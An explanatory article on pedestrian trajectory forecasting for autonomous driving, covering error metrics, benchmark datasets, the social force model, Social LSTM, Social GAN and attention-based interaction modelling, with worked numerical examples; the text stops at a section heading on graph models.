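# Social interaction modelling in pedestrian trajectory prediction and its limits for vulnerable road users

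## What a pedestrian forecast is and how its error is measured

Pedestrian trajectory prediction, or forecasting, estimates where people on foot will be over the next few seconds, mostly from where they have just been. Self-driving cars and mobile robots need these forecasts to move safely among people. Since 2016, many models have also used the movements of people nearby, on the reasoning that walkers make room for each other, and later models have added vehicles, crossings and traffic signals. It is hard to tell from published scores how much these additions improve forecasts on real roads, partly because of how researchers compute the scores.

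Suppose a car is 55 metres from a zebra crossing and approaching at 50 km/h, so it will reach the crossing in about four seconds. A woman on the pavement is walking towards the kerb. A man with a pushchair is coming the other way, so one of them will have to step aside, and a cyclist is about to pass in front of them both. Whether the car should brake depends on where the woman will be when the car gets there.

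The car's software handles the scene in stages. Detection finds the people and vehicles in each new set of camera images and laser scans. Tracking links each person's detections over time into a sequence of positions called a track. Forecasting extends each track a few seconds into the future, and planning then chooses the car's speed and path. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025) object in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* that the usual benchmarks test forecasting apart from the other stages and assume flawless input. On the road, a tracker loses people behind parked vans, and its mistakes carry over into the forecast.

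Some systems forecast directly from sensor data instead of from finished tracks. *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this perception-based forecasting, and calls forecasting from tracks and maps scenario-based. The standard pedestrian benchmarks are scenario-based.

### The people at risk

The woman, the man and the cyclist are vulnerable road users, people on or near the road without a vehicle body around them. Scooter riders and wheelchair users are too. The World Health Organization (WHO) also includes motorcyclists, as in its fact sheet *Road traffic injuries* (2026), so its figures for vulnerable road users cover a wider group than the one described here.

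WHO's latest total is 1.16 million road deaths in 2025 (*Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed*, 2026). More than half of the dead were walking, cycling or riding a motorcycle, but the release gives no separate number for pedestrians. The most recent breakdown, in WHO's *Despite notable progress, road safety remains urgent global issue* (2023), is for 2021, when 274,000 pedestrians and 71,000 cyclists died, 23 and 6 per cent of all road deaths. Users of e-scooters and similar devices made up another 3 per cent. Together, these three groups, which are the vulnerable road users in the narrower sense, accounted for roughly a third of deaths. Including motorcyclists and other riders of powered two- and three-wheelers raises the share to 53 per cent. The breakdown does not list wheelchair users separately, although governments promised special attention to people with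 disabilities in the United Nations' *Progress declaration of the high-level meeting on improving global road safety* (2026).

Slightly earlier warning can greatly reduce a pedestrian's risk of death. According to the WHO fact sheet, the risk of death for a pedestrian hit by the front of a car rises 4.5 times between 50 and 65 km/h. A car braking hard on a dry road, at about 7 metres per second squared, slows by 15 km/h in 0.6 seconds. A forecast that starts the braking 0.6 seconds sooner could therefore reduce the impact speed from 65 to 50 km/h, provided it correctly predicts where the person is going.

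### The task in symbols

Seen from above, each person is a point on the ground. Let $p_i^t$ be the position of person $i$ at step $t$, in metres. In the usual set-up a step lasts 0.4 seconds. The model receives eight positions for everyone in the scene (3.2 seconds) and has to produce the next twelve positions (4.8 seconds) of one person, the target:

$$\hat p_1^{\,9},\ldots,\hat p_1^{\,20} = f\big(\{p_i^t : i=1,\ldots,N,\ t=1,\ldots,8\}\big)$$

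Person 1 is the target here, and the hat marks a forecast position. Persons 2 to $N$ are the neighbours, the other road users whose movement the model takes as input. On a street they may include cars and cyclists, and $f$ may also take a map as input. Interaction modelling is any part of $f$ that lets the neighbours change the target's forecast. To cover the whole scene, the model treats each person as the target in turn or forecasts everyone at once. The eight-in, twelve-out convention is still in use, and *Social Graph Mamba* (Nguyen and Liu, 2026) tests its model with it.

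The simplest choice of $f$ ignores the neighbours altogether. The constant velocity model assumes that the person will keep the speed and direction last observed:

$$\hat p_1^{\,8+k} = p_1^8 + k\,(p_1^8 - p_1^7)$$

If the woman moved 0.5 metres between the last two observations, the model places her another 0.5 metres along the same line at every step, which puts her 6 metres further on after twelve steps. It needs no training and uses only the last two of the eight observed positions. Because it ignores interaction, it is a natural baseline for models that include it. On the most popular benchmark, several neural networks have failed to beat it when each was limited to one forecast.

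### Average and final error

Two measures dominate the field. The average displacement error (ADE) is the distance between the forecast position and the true one, averaged over all the forecast steps. The final displacement error (FDE) is that distance at the last step alone:

$$\text{ADE}=\frac{1}{12}\sum_{t=9}^{20}\lVert \hat p_1^{\,t}-p_1^t\rVert,\qquad \text{FDE}=\lVert \hat p_1^{\,20}-p_1^{20}\rVert$$

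If a three-step forecast is off by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 metres, its ADE is 0.9 divided by 3, or 0.3 metres, and its FDE is the last error, 0.5 metres. Errors usually grow with time, as they do here, so the FDE tends to be larger than the ADE. Evaluators then average both numbers over everyone in the test data.

Both measures are easy to compute and interpret, but they ignore some differences that matter to a driver. An error of half a metre along the pavement counts as much as an error of half a metre into the road. Averaging over people also hides rare large errors. If a model is off by 0.2 metres for 99 people who walk straight on and by 3 metres for one who steps off the kerb, its average error is 0.228 metres, only slightly above the 0.2 metres for the other 99.

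### Best-of-K scoring

The woman at the kerb may cross or she may wait. A model that predicts only one path can do badly either way, and if it is trained to minimise average distance, it may predict that she stops halfway into the lane, a compromise that is the least likely outcome. For this reason, most models since 2018 produce several forecasts per person. Evaluators commonly take $K$ of them, usually 20, and score only the one closest to the path the person took. This is called best-of-K scoring, and papers often label its results minADE and minFDE.

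Picking the closest forecast requires knowing the path the pedestrian actually took. An extra forecast can lower a best-of-K score but never raise it. Suppose the model rates the earlier forecast, with an ADE of 0.3 metres, as the most likely. If it adds a second forecast that veers left and has an ADE of 1.2 metres, the best-of-2 score is still 0.3. If it then adds a third with an ADE of 0.1 metres, the best-of-3 score drops to 0.1, although the forecast the model rates most likely is as wrong as before.

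With 20 forecasts, one can easily be accurate by luck. If each forecast is an independent random draw with a 10 per cent chance of landing close to the true path, the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is $1-0.9^{20}$, or 88 per cent.

Uhlemann, Fent and Lienkamp (2023), in *Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods with Respect to Autonomous Driving*, measured how the number of forecasts allowed affects the error of published models. AgentFormer, a neural network from 2021, had the lowest error of the six methods when allowed 20 forecasts, with an ADE of 0.233 metres and an FDE of 0.393 metres. Limited to one forecast, it fell to second last, and its FDE rose above a metre. The comparison is slightly unfair to AgentFormer, because the component that spreads out its 20 forecasts does not work for a single one and the team had to use a version without it. But the ADE of Trajectron++,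 a model from 2020 that came second with 20 forecasts, also rose from about 0.27 metres to 0.555 metres.

Nguyen and Liu varied the number of forecasts in simulated crowds. Going from one forecast to five cut the best-of-K ADE from 0.85 to 0.07 metres and the ordinary ADE from 0.85 to 0.12. Going from five to 20 cut the best-of-K ADE further, to 0.05 metres, while the ordinary ADE stayed at 0.12. The initial drop in both scores suggests that a model may learn better when it can represent several futures, so the gain need not all come from the scoring.

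The right score depends on what the planner does with the forecasts. Uhlemann and colleagues argue for scoring the single most likely forecast because planners usually work with one path per person. A planner that weighs several possible paths could make good use of 20 forecasts, but it would need to know how probable each one is, and best-of-K scoring does not account for those probabilities.

### Probabilities, misses and collisions

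Negative log-likelihood does take them into account. Here the model's output is a probability density over the ground, high where the person will probably be and low elsewhere. The score is minus the logarithm of the density at the place where the person turned up, averaged over steps and people; lower is better. If the density is a round bell curve with spread $\sigma$ and the person ends up at distance $d$ from its centre, the score is

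$$\ln(2\pi\sigma^2)+\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Negative log-likelihood takes into account a forecast's spread as well as its displacement error, and lower scores are better. If a circular Gaussian forecast is centred half a metre from the pedestrian's true position, it scores 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. An overconfident forecast with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres scores 9.7, and a vague one with 2 metres scores 3.3, although all three have the same displacement error. When a model produces only sample paths, evaluators first have to fit a density to the samples, and the score depends somewhat on how they do it.

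The miss rate is the share of cases in which none of the $K$ forecasts ends within a set distance of the true end point. A common threshold is two metres, which suits cars better than pedestrians, because two metres can separate a person waiting at the kerb from one standing in the traffic lane.

The collision rate is the share of forecasts in which the target comes closer to a neighbour than some small distance, such as 0.2 metres. Some evaluators check the target's forecast against the neighbours' forecasts and others against the neighbours' actual paths, so two published rates may not be comparable. Forecasts with a low collision rate are physically plausible, since people rarely collide, but they can still be inaccurate. For example, a model that predicted everyone would stand still a metre apart would have a rate of zero. The collision rate also does not measure how often vehicles hit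 people.

### Where the data come from

Six datasets supply most of the evidence on pedestrian forecasts.

| Dataset | Where and how recorded | Who is in it | Usual seconds observed / forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH/UCY | From above, at two places in Zurich and on a campus and a shopping street in Cyprus | Pedestrians | 3.2 / 4.8 |
| Stanford Drone Dataset | By drone, over a university campus in California | Pedestrians, cyclists, skateboarders, some cars | 3.2 / 4.8 |
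| inD | By drone, over four intersections in Aachen, Germany | Cars, lorries, cyclists, pedestrians | Varies by study |
| nuScenes | From sensor-equipped cars in Boston and Singapore | Motor vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians | 2 / 6 |
| Argoverse 2 | From sensor-equipped cars in six US cities | Motor vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians | 5 / 6 |
| Waymo Open Motion Dataset | From self-driving test cars in six US cities | Motor vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians | 1 / 8 |

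The last four contain ordinary road traffic. The Stanford recordings have some slow campus traffic, while ETH/UCY has almost none, and its data contain only pedestrian positions. Yet researchers compare most pedestrian models on ETH/UCY. Uhlemann and colleagues attribute this partly to evaluation on the road datasets, which focuses mainly on vehicles.

Scores from different rows of the table are not directly comparable. An error after eight seconds will normally be larger than one after 4.8, and researchers often report results on the Stanford data in pixels of the drone's image, which have no fixed length in metres. The Nguyen and Liu model, for instance, has a best-of-20 ADE of 0.23 metres on ETH/UCY and 5.98 pixels on the Stanford data.

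All six datasets were recorded in high-income countries, but 92 per cent of road deaths occur in low- and middle-income countries, according to the United Nations' *Improving global road safety* (2026).

ETH/UCY has five scenes (ETH, Hotel, Univ, Zara1 and Zara2), and the standard method is leave-one-scene-out testing. Researchers train a model on four scenes, test it on the fifth, repeat this until each scene has served once as the test, and average the five results. This guards against rewarding a model that has only learned the layout of one square or pavement. But the average can hide large differences between scenes. Nguyen and Liu's 0.23 metres includes 0.13 on Hotel and 0.37 on ETH, a far larger gap than the few centimetres that separate the leading models. The test scene also resembles the training scenes, since all of them show people on foot with no cars to avoid. And each published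 average comes from five separately trained models, whereas a vehicle would have to rely on one, as Uhlemann and colleagues point out.

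## From social forces to Social LSTM

The best-known model of how pedestrians affect each other comes from physics. Helbing and Molnár (1995), in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, treated each pedestrian as a particle pulled towards a goal and pushed away from other people and walls. These forces represent the pedestrian's own motivation to change speed or direction rather than physical contact, as when someone steps aside for a pushchair. In 2016, Social LSTM replaced the hand-written forces with a neural network that learns from recorded paths, and many later pedestrian models build on it.

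### Pushes and pulls

In the social force model, a person's velocity $v_1$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dv_1}{dt}=\frac{v_1^{*}-v_1}{\tau}+\sum_{j=2}^{N} f_{1j}+\sum_{B} f_{1B}$$

The first term pulls the person toward her goal. $v_1^{*}$ is the velocity she would choose on an empty pavement, pointing straight at the goal, and $\tau$ sets how quickly she returns to it after a disturbance. Helbing and Molnár set $\tau$ to half a second. The two sums are the repulsion from every other person $j$ and every border $B$, such as a wall or the edge of a street. The full model also has a term for attraction (to friends or shop windows, for example) and a random term, but the simulations used neither.

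Suppose the woman wants to walk at 1.34 m/s, the average in those simulations, but has slowed to 1 m/s. The goal term accelerates her by 0.34/0.5 = 0.68 m/s². A man standing $r$ metres in front of her produces an opposing acceleration of $7e^{-r/0.3}$ m/s². At half a metre this is 1.3 m/s², which outweighs the goal term. It falls to 0.25 m/s² at one metre and almost zero at three metres.

A walking person affects another pedestrian from further away than someone standing still, because the model stretches the walker's zone of repulsion along the path he will cover in the next two seconds. If he walks straight towards her at 1.34 m/s, she decelerates at 0.45 m/s² when he is still three metres away. People outside her field of view, which the model sets at 200 degrees, have half the effect.

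These few terms produce patterns that nobody explicitly programmed. When simulated pedestrians walked in both directions along a walkway 10 metres wide, they formed about four lanes, each moving in one direction. When two opposing groups met at a narrow door, one group passed through until pressure from the other stopped it, and then the flow reversed. Both patterns also occur in real crowds.

### What hand-set forces leave out

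To forecast with this model, one has to supply each pedestrian's goal. Helbing and Molnár class the choice of destination as a complex decision that needs a different kind of model. *Human Trajectory Forecasting in Crowds* (Kothari, Kreiss and Alahi, 2020) used social forces as a baseline and inferred each goal from the path observed so far. If the woman has been walking along the pavement and is about to turn onto the crossing, a goal inferred this way will be wrong, and no repulsion term can correct it.

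Symmetry also causes problems. Two people walking exactly head-on push each other straight back, so without the random term both slow down and neither steps aside. Similarly, when the woman walks towards the midpoint between two people standing side by side, their sideways pushes cancel and their backward pushes add up. She slows down without turning, whereas a real pedestrian would probably go round the pair.

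This second case illustrates a general objection. Moussaïd, Helbing and Theraulaz (2011), in *How simple rules determine pedestrian behavior and crowd disasters*, pointed out that summing pairwise forces treats each neighbour's effect as if the others were absent. The modeller then has to decide which neighbours to include and how to weight them, and the formulas become hard to calibrate. Helbing had helped to found this family of models. The paper proposed two rules instead. A walker picks the direction that allows the most direct route to the destination given the obstacles in view, and keeps a speed at which the nearest obstacle in that direction is at least half a second away. The rules reproduced the paths of volunteers passing each other in a laboratory corridor, but they still need a destination as input.

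Other researchers kept the forces and changed the inputs. In *A Modification of the Social Force Model by Foresight* (2009), Steffen proposed computing the repulsion from positions extrapolated about a second ahead, because people act on where others will soon be. In *Learning to predict human behaviour in crowded scenes* (2017), Alahi, Ramanathan and colleagues objected that earlier models used one set of parameters for a whole crowd, although someone in a hurry will pass closer to others than someone out for a stroll. They grouped walkers by how much distance they keep and how early they start to swerve, and gave each group its own parameters. On ETH/UCY, this lowered the ADE of a social force model only from 0.39 to 0.37 metres and left the FDE at 0.60.

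Judging social force models by such errors alone is a little unfair. Korbmacher and Tordeux (2021) observe in *Review of Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods* that these models exist mainly to explain how crowds behave, and that forecasts of individual paths are a by-product. Their few parameters have a physical meaning, so a planner can change the preferred walking speed or spacing and see what happens. Neural networks forecast more accurately over a few metres and a few seconds, but they have no parameters that a planner can adjust in this way.

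### Recurrent networks and LSTM cells

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the outputs fit a set of examples. A recurrent network is a version for sequences. It processes one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. In its simplest form,

$$h^t=\tanh\big(Wx^t+Uh^{t-1}+b\big)$$

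where $x^t$ is the input at step $t$ (a position, say), $h^t$ is the hidden state, and $W$, $U$ and $b$ hold the weights, which are the same at every step. The function $\tanh$ squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. Since every hidden state depends on the one before, it can in principle summarise the whole path so far, including whether the person has been slowing down or drifting towards the kerb.

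In practice, simple recurrent networks quickly lose information about early inputs. Graves (2013), in *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks*, explains that this is a problem when a network has to continue a sequence, because each prediction becomes the next input. If the network relies only on the last few inputs, it soon relies entirely on its own predictions and has little chance to recover from a mistake.

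The long short-term memory (LSTM) cell reduces this problem with a second list of numbers, the cell state $c^t$:

$$c^t=f^t c^{t-1}+i^t g^t,\qquad h^t=o^t\tanh(c^t)$$

The network computes a candidate value $g^t$ from the new input and the previous hidden state. It also computes three gates, each with a value between 0 and 1 for every entry in the cell state. The forget gate $f^t$ sets how much of the old cell state stays, the input gate $i^t$ sets how much of the candidate is added, and the output gate $o^t$ sets how much of the result goes into the hidden state. Training determines when the gates open and close. If an entry is 0.8, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.1 and the candidate is 0.5, the new value is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77. When the forget gate is near 1 and the input gate is near 0, an entry can last many steps almost unchanged.

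Graves used LSTM networks to generate handwriting by predicting where the pen would go next. A pedestrian's path seen from above is also a sequence of points on a flat surface, but it depends partly on the movements of other people nearby.

### Social LSTM step by step

*Social LSTM* (Alahi, Goel and colleagues, 2016) adapted Graves's method to pedestrians and added a connection between neighbours. According to *Recent Deep Learning in Crowd Behaviour Analysis* (Yue and Wang, 2025), this was the first use of recurrent networks for trajectory prediction.

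Social LSTM runs one LSTM for each person in the scene. The LSTMs share the same weights, so the model can handle any number of people, and what it learns from one person applies to the rest. Each person has a separate hidden state, a list of 128 numbers that changes with that person's path.

At every step, the model lays a square grid over the ground around the target and sorts the neighbours into its cells. It then adds up the hidden states of the neighbours in each cell. This is social pooling:

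$$H_i^t(m,n)=\sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}_i}\mathbf{1}_{mn}\big[p_j^t-p_i^t\big]\,h_j^{t-1}$$

Here $\mathcal{N}_i$ is the set of person $i$'s neighbours, and $\mathbf{1}_{mn}$ equals 1 if neighbour $j$ stands in cell $(m,n)$ and 0 otherwise. The hidden states come from the previous step because the model has not yet computed the current ones. The result $H_i^t$ is a tensor that holds, for each cell, a list of numbers as long as a hidden state. Its size is the same whether person $i$ has two neighbours or 20. Alahi and colleagues set the grid size to 32 and summed the cells in eight-by-eight blocks, which leaves a four-by-four grid containing 2,048 numbers.

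The model next turns the person's position and the pooled tensor into two shorter lists, called embeddings, and passes both to that person's LSTM:

$$e_i^t=\phi(p_i^t;W_e),\qquad a_i^t=\phi(H_i^t;W_a),\qquad h_i^t=\mathrm{LSTM}\big(h_i^{t-1},e_i^t,a_i^t;W_l\big)$$

The function $\phi$ multiplies its input by a weight matrix and replaces negative results with zero. The summing involves no weights, so anything the model learns about what a neighbour in a given cell implies must be stored in $W_a$ and the LSTM. The model even has to learn that people in front matter more than people behind, which Helbing and Molnár specified by hand. The grid makes this harder because its axes follow the map rather than the person's walking direction.

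From the new hidden state, the model computes five numbers that describe a bell curve over the ground for the person's next position: its centre (two coordinates), its spread in each direction and the correlation between the two. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the recorded positions:

$$L_i=-\sum_{t=9}^{20}\log P\big(p_i^t\mid\mu_i^t,\sigma_i^t,\rho_i^t\big)$$

This is the score from the previous section, with an elliptical bell curve in place of a round one. Because pooling connects the LSTMs, an error in the woman's forecast also adjusts how the model encodes the man whose hidden state went into her grid. The loss rewards only closeness to the recorded path, so there is no extra penalty when two forecasts collide, though some later versions add one.

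When the model makes a forecast, it receives true positions only up to step 8. It draws a position for step 9 from the bell curve, treats it as observed, and repeats this up to step 20. It does this for everyone and builds the grids from forecast positions too, so an error about the man with the pushchair can put him in the wrong cell of the woman's grid and make her forecast less accurate as well. Alahi and colleagues describe the model as predicting all paths jointly, but as Yue and Wang make clear, it treats people's next positions as independent once it has computed the bell curves. It can therefore forecast that two people who meet head-on will both step to the same side, and it can react only at the following step.

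### What summing keeps and loses

A small example shows what reaches the target's LSTM. Suppose the hidden state has two numbers instead of 128, and the first is positive for people walking towards the target and negative for people walking away. In a trained network, single numbers rarely have such a clear meaning. The target is a woman with three neighbours. Ann and Ben are in the cell ahead of her, with Ann walking towards her and Ben walking away. Carl is in the cell to her left.

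| Cell | Hidden states | Social pooling | Positions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | Ann (0.8, 0.3), Ben (−0.8, 0.3) | (0.0, 0.6) | 2 |
| Left | Carl (0.1, 0.6) | (0.1, 0.6) | 1 |
| Any other | None | (0.0, 0.0) | 0 |

The sum keeps the neighbours' rough locations, and Carl's state is unchanged because he is alone in his cell, but Ann's approach is lost. The woman's LSTM would receive the same numbers if Ann and Ben were both standing still, each with a state of (0.0, 0.3), or if one person with a state of (0.0, 0.6) stood there alone. With 128 numbers, exact cancellation is unlikely, but the model still cannot separate one person's contribution from another's.

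The last column shows the occupancy map, a simpler variant that Alahi and colleagues also tested. It replaces each hidden state with a 1, so each cell holds a count of the people in it. In this example, the count preserves the fact that two people are ahead, which the sum of hidden states loses.

Kothari and colleagues tested a network that sums information about neighbours without a grid, and it did no better than one that ignored neighbours. They attribute this both to the sum losing each neighbour's identity and to the network using absolute positions instead of positions relative to the target. The test therefore does not isolate the effect of summing.

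### The original results

Alahi and colleagues tested the model on each of the five ETH/UCY scenes after training it on the other four. The table gives errors in metres, averaged over the scenes. The middle column covers only the parts of each path where the person was turning or changing speed.

| Method | ADE | ADE on non-linear parts | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear extrapolation | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
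| Collision-avoidance force only | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Social forces, with groups and predicted destinations | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Interacting Gaussian processes, given the true destination | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| LSTM without pooling | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.98 |
| LSTM with occupancy map | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| Social LSTM | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.61 |

Pooling lowered the LSTM's ADE by 39 per cent, from 0.44 to 0.27 metres. Without pooling, the LSTM's predicted end points were as far from the true ones as those from linear extrapolation. The gain from accounting for neighbours therefore looks large, although later work, including *Social GAN* (Gupta, Johnson and colleagues, 2018), failed to reproduce it.

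Social LSTM had a clearly lower average error than social forces, 0.27 metres against 0.39, but their final errors were almost equal, at 0.61 and 0.60. The final errors were this close because of the ETH scene, where Social LSTM's was 1.07 metres and social forces' was 0.59. Over the other four scenes, Social LSTM's final error averaged 0.50 metres, against 0.61 for social forces. Alahi and colleagues suggest that in the sparser ETH and Hotel scenes, people's destinations shape their paths more than their neighbours do. The ETH results fit this, since the social force baseline was a 2011 version that estimates each person's destination, and the lowest final error there, 0.43 metres, came from the Gaussian-process method, a statistical model that received the true destination. On Hotel, however, Social LSTM beat both. The comparison is also weak evidence about the 1995 model, which cannot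 estimate destinations.

Oddly, all three LSTM versions score better in the non-linear column than on whole paths, even though the non-linear parts of a path should be harder to predict. Linear extrapolation does worse on these parts, as expected.

The values also don't match those in later papers. Gupta and colleagues measured an ADE of 0.79 metres for a linear baseline over 4.8 seconds and 0.54 over 3.2 seconds. The linear baseline in the table scored 0.53, nominally over 4.8 seconds. The two baselines are not identical, but such a large gap for such a simple method suggests that the teams prepared the data or computed the errors differently. Alahi and colleagues also describe their average error as a mean square error, whereas later work averages plain distances. It is therefore safer to compare values within the table than to compare them with those in other papers.

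Alahi and colleagues also looked at individual forecasts. In one scene, the model predicted that a man would stop to let another person pass, and the predicted stopping point moved closer to the true one as the model received more of his path. In other cases, it predicted that people would slow down behind someone walking ahead earlier than they actually did.

### Positions or hidden states

The occupancy map, which only counts the people in each cell, had an average error of 0.28 metres, against 0.27 for full social pooling. It achieved 16 of the 17 centimetres by which full pooling reduced the LSTM's error. Alahi and colleagues had expected hidden states to help more. They argued that a model can avoid an immediate collision using only the neighbours' positions, but needs information about how they are moving to change path smoothly and avoid a later one.

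The remaining centimetre of difference comes from a single scene, the university campus, where Social LSTM had an ADE of 0.27 metres and the occupancy-map version 0.35. Both average exactly 0.27 over the other four scenes. Alahi and colleagues attribute the advantage of hidden states to crowding, since the campus scene belongs to the more crowded UCY recordings. But the two Zara scenes also belong to UCY, and the differences there were zero and three centimetres. Crowding may still explain the advantage, but one scene is weak evidence for it.

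Neighbours' movements can still inform the prediction through the occupancy map. The target's LSTM receives the map at every step, so when a neighbour moves from one cell to the next, the LSTM can pick up the motion from the changing counts. Hidden states may therefore add little to the sequence of maps, and summing them removes part of what they do add. Displacement error may also be the wrong measure for detecting the difference they make.

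Kothari and two colleagues, including Alahi, who led the work on Social LSTM, ran an experiment that bears on this last possibility. They built several networks that differed only in what they pooled, including one that pooled each neighbour's velocity relative to the target. They tested the networks on real scenes chosen because the target was interacting with someone. The last column gives the share of cases in which the target's forecast collided with a neighbour's forecast.

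| What the grid holds | ADE (m) | FDE (m) | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no pooling) | 0.60 | 1.30 | 13.6% |
| Positions | 0.58 | 1.24 | 9.1% |
| Hidden states | 0.53 | 1.14 | 6.7% |
| Relative velocities | 0.56 | 1.22 | 5.4% |

The average errors lie within seven centimetres of each other, while the collision rate falls by more than half from the first row to the last. Information about neighbours' motion seems to help a network keep people apart, but this benefit barely shows in the average error. Hidden states gave the most accurate paths but not the fewest collisions. Kothari and colleagues argue that training for accuracy does not push the hidden states to encode the information a network needs to avoid collisions, whereas relative velocities provide it directly. Forecasts were also faster with relative velocities, taking 0.022 seconds each, compared with 0.081 with hidden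 states.

The gain is also split in nearly the opposite way to the original. In this test, positions reduced the average error by two centimetres and hidden states reduced it by a further five. The total gain was 12 per cent, against 39 per cent in the original table, even though these scenes should favour interaction modelling. The near-tie between positions and hidden states in 2016 therefore seems to depend on particular scenes and settings, and it is weak support for any general claim about which information about neighbours a model needs.

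### Given coordinates and simulated crowds

Alahi and colleagues assume, as in the usual benchmarks, that an earlier process has extracted the coordinates of every person at every step. If the coordinates come from a tracker, neighbours can be missing from the grid, and a hidden state can mix the paths of two people. Pooling could then carry one person's tracking error into the forecasts of everyone nearby.

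The other choice concerns the settings that training does not adjust, such as the size of the grid and of the hidden state. Alahi and colleagues chose them by testing candidates on crowds of about 30 people simulated with a social force model. The network learned its weights from real paths, but these settings suited simulated people who repel each other according to a formula. Social LSTM is therefore more closely tied to hand-written forces than its description as a data-driven method suggests. Gupta and colleagues report that the original team also trained the model on synthetic data before fine-tuning it on real data, though the 2016 paper mentions the simulations only in connection with choosing settings. If Gupta and colleagues are right, the extra training may be one reason why their own version, which used no synthetic data, did worse.

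Neighbourhood size shows how much such settings can matter. Zhang and colleagues (2019) report in *SR-LSTM* that the recommended value of 32 is in image pixels, so the distance it covers on the ground varies between recordings. They re-ran the model with neighbourhoods of two and ten metres. The two-metre version outperformed an LSTM without pooling, but the ten-metre version could not use the more distant neighbours it included.

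A range of a few metres may be enough among people on foot. But a car at 50 km/h covers ten metres in 0.7 seconds, so a pedestrian at the kerb would normally have reacted to it before it entered even the larger neighbourhood. Alahi and colleagues left mixed traffic to future work and proposed giving bicycles, skateboards and carts their own labels in the occupancy map.

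## Attention, graphs and joint forecasts after Social LSTM

Most neural forecasters since Social LSTM have the same three parts. A history encoder turns each person's observed path into a list of numbers $h_i$, such as an LSTM's hidden state. An interaction encoder combines the lists of the neighbours into a summary $s_i$ for the target. A decoder turns both into future positions:

$$h_i=\mathrm{Enc}\big(p_i^1,\ldots,p_i^8\big),\qquad s_i=\mathrm{Int}\big(h_i,\{h_j: j\neq i\}\big),\qquad \hat p_i^{\,9},\ldots,\hat p_i^{\,20}=\mathrm{Dec}(h_i,s_i)$$

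In Social LSTM, the same LSTM is both the history encoder and the decoder, and social pooling is the interaction encoder. Some later models combine these three parts or run them in a different order, but separating the parts makes the models easier to compare. The models differ most in which neighbours the interaction encoder includes and how it weights them.

### Pooling over the whole scene

Social pooling leaves out anyone beyond the edge of the grid, and the model has to rebuild every grid at every step. Social GAN removed the grid. For each target, it passes the hidden state of every other person in the scene, together with their position relative to the target, through a small network that outputs a list of numbers for each neighbour. Max-pooling then keeps the largest value at each place across the lists, so the summary has the same length however many neighbours there are. Gupta and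 colleagues supplied this summary to the decoder once, at the end of the observed path, and report that this made the model 16 times as fast as Social LSTM.

In the social pooling example, Ann, Ben and Carl had hidden states (0.8, 0.3), (−0.8, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.6). If the small network left these numbers unchanged, max-pooling would give (0.8, 0.6). This keeps the information that Ann is approaching, because Ben's negative number no longer cancels hers. But the summary contains nothing from Ben, and it matches none of the three people because it combines Ann's first number with Carl's second. Max-pooling also loses the number of people, since ten people identical to Ann would give the same result as one.

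Social GAN also changed the decoder, because a model trained to minimise average distance from the recorded path predicts a compromise between possible paths. The new decoder receives random numbers along with the summary, so each draw can produce a different path. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish recorded paths from generated ones, and the decoder learns to produce paths that the discriminator classifies as recorded. This is called a generative adversarial network (GAN). Gupta and colleagues hoped that the discriminator would learn unwritten rules of walking without anyone having to specify them.

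At first, the random numbers made little difference, and the draws came out nearly alike. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a variety loss:

$$L_{\text{variety}}=\min_{k}\big\lVert Y_i-\hat Y_i^{(k)}\big\rVert$$

Here $Y_i$ is the recorded path and $\hat Y_i^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th draw. The objective counts only the closest draw, so one draw can go left and another right without a penalty for the wrong one. It uses best-of-K scoring for training and, like that scoring, ignores how probable each path is. Only the discriminator discourages implausible draws.

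### Attention

Summing treats all neighbours in a cell equally, and max-pooling selects numbers without regard to whose they are. Attention instead gives each neighbour a weight that depends on the situation. From the target's hidden state, the model computes a list of numbers called a query, $q$. From each neighbour's hidden state it computes a key, $k_j$, and a value, $v_j$. Training sets the matrices that produce these lists. The weights and the summary are then

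$$\alpha_j=\frac{\exp\big(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d\big)}{\sum_{m}\exp\big(q\cdot k_m/\sqrt d\big)},\qquad s=\sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

The score $q\cdot k_j$ is high when the query and key have large numbers of the same sign in the same places. Dividing by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the length of the lists, keeps scores from growing just because the lists are longer. The exponentials make every weight positive, and dividing by their sum makes the weights add up to 1.

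Suppose the woman's query produces scaled scores of 2 for Ann, who is walking towards her, 0 for Ben and 1 for Carl. For simplicity, the values are the hidden states from before.

| Neighbour | Score | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (0.8, 0.3) |
| Ben | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (−0.8, 0.3) |
| Carl | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (0.1, 0.6) |

The first number in the summary is 0.665 × 0.8 − 0.090 × 0.8 + 0.245 × 0.1 = 0.48, and the second is 0.37. Ann contributes most to the first number, although Ben still reduces it a little.

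The weights are relative. If Ann turned round and her score fell to 0, Carl's weight would rise from 0.245 to 0.576 even though his own behaviour had not changed. If Ben were the only neighbour, his weight would be 1 however far away he was, so the model would have to learn a value close to zero for him to keep his influence small. A large weight therefore does not by itself mean a large effect on the forecast. Attention also partly hides the number of neighbours. Adding a second person identical to Ann would give the pair a combined weight of only 0.80, compared with 0.665 for Ann alone, and if all the neighbours were identical, the summary would be the same for one neighbour as for ten.

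Attention allows for asymmetric relationships. The query and the key come from different matrices, so a woman's weight on a man with a pushchair need not equal his weight on her. Computing time increases because the number of scores grows with the square of the number of people, to about 2,500 for a crowd of 50.

### Graphs with and without direction

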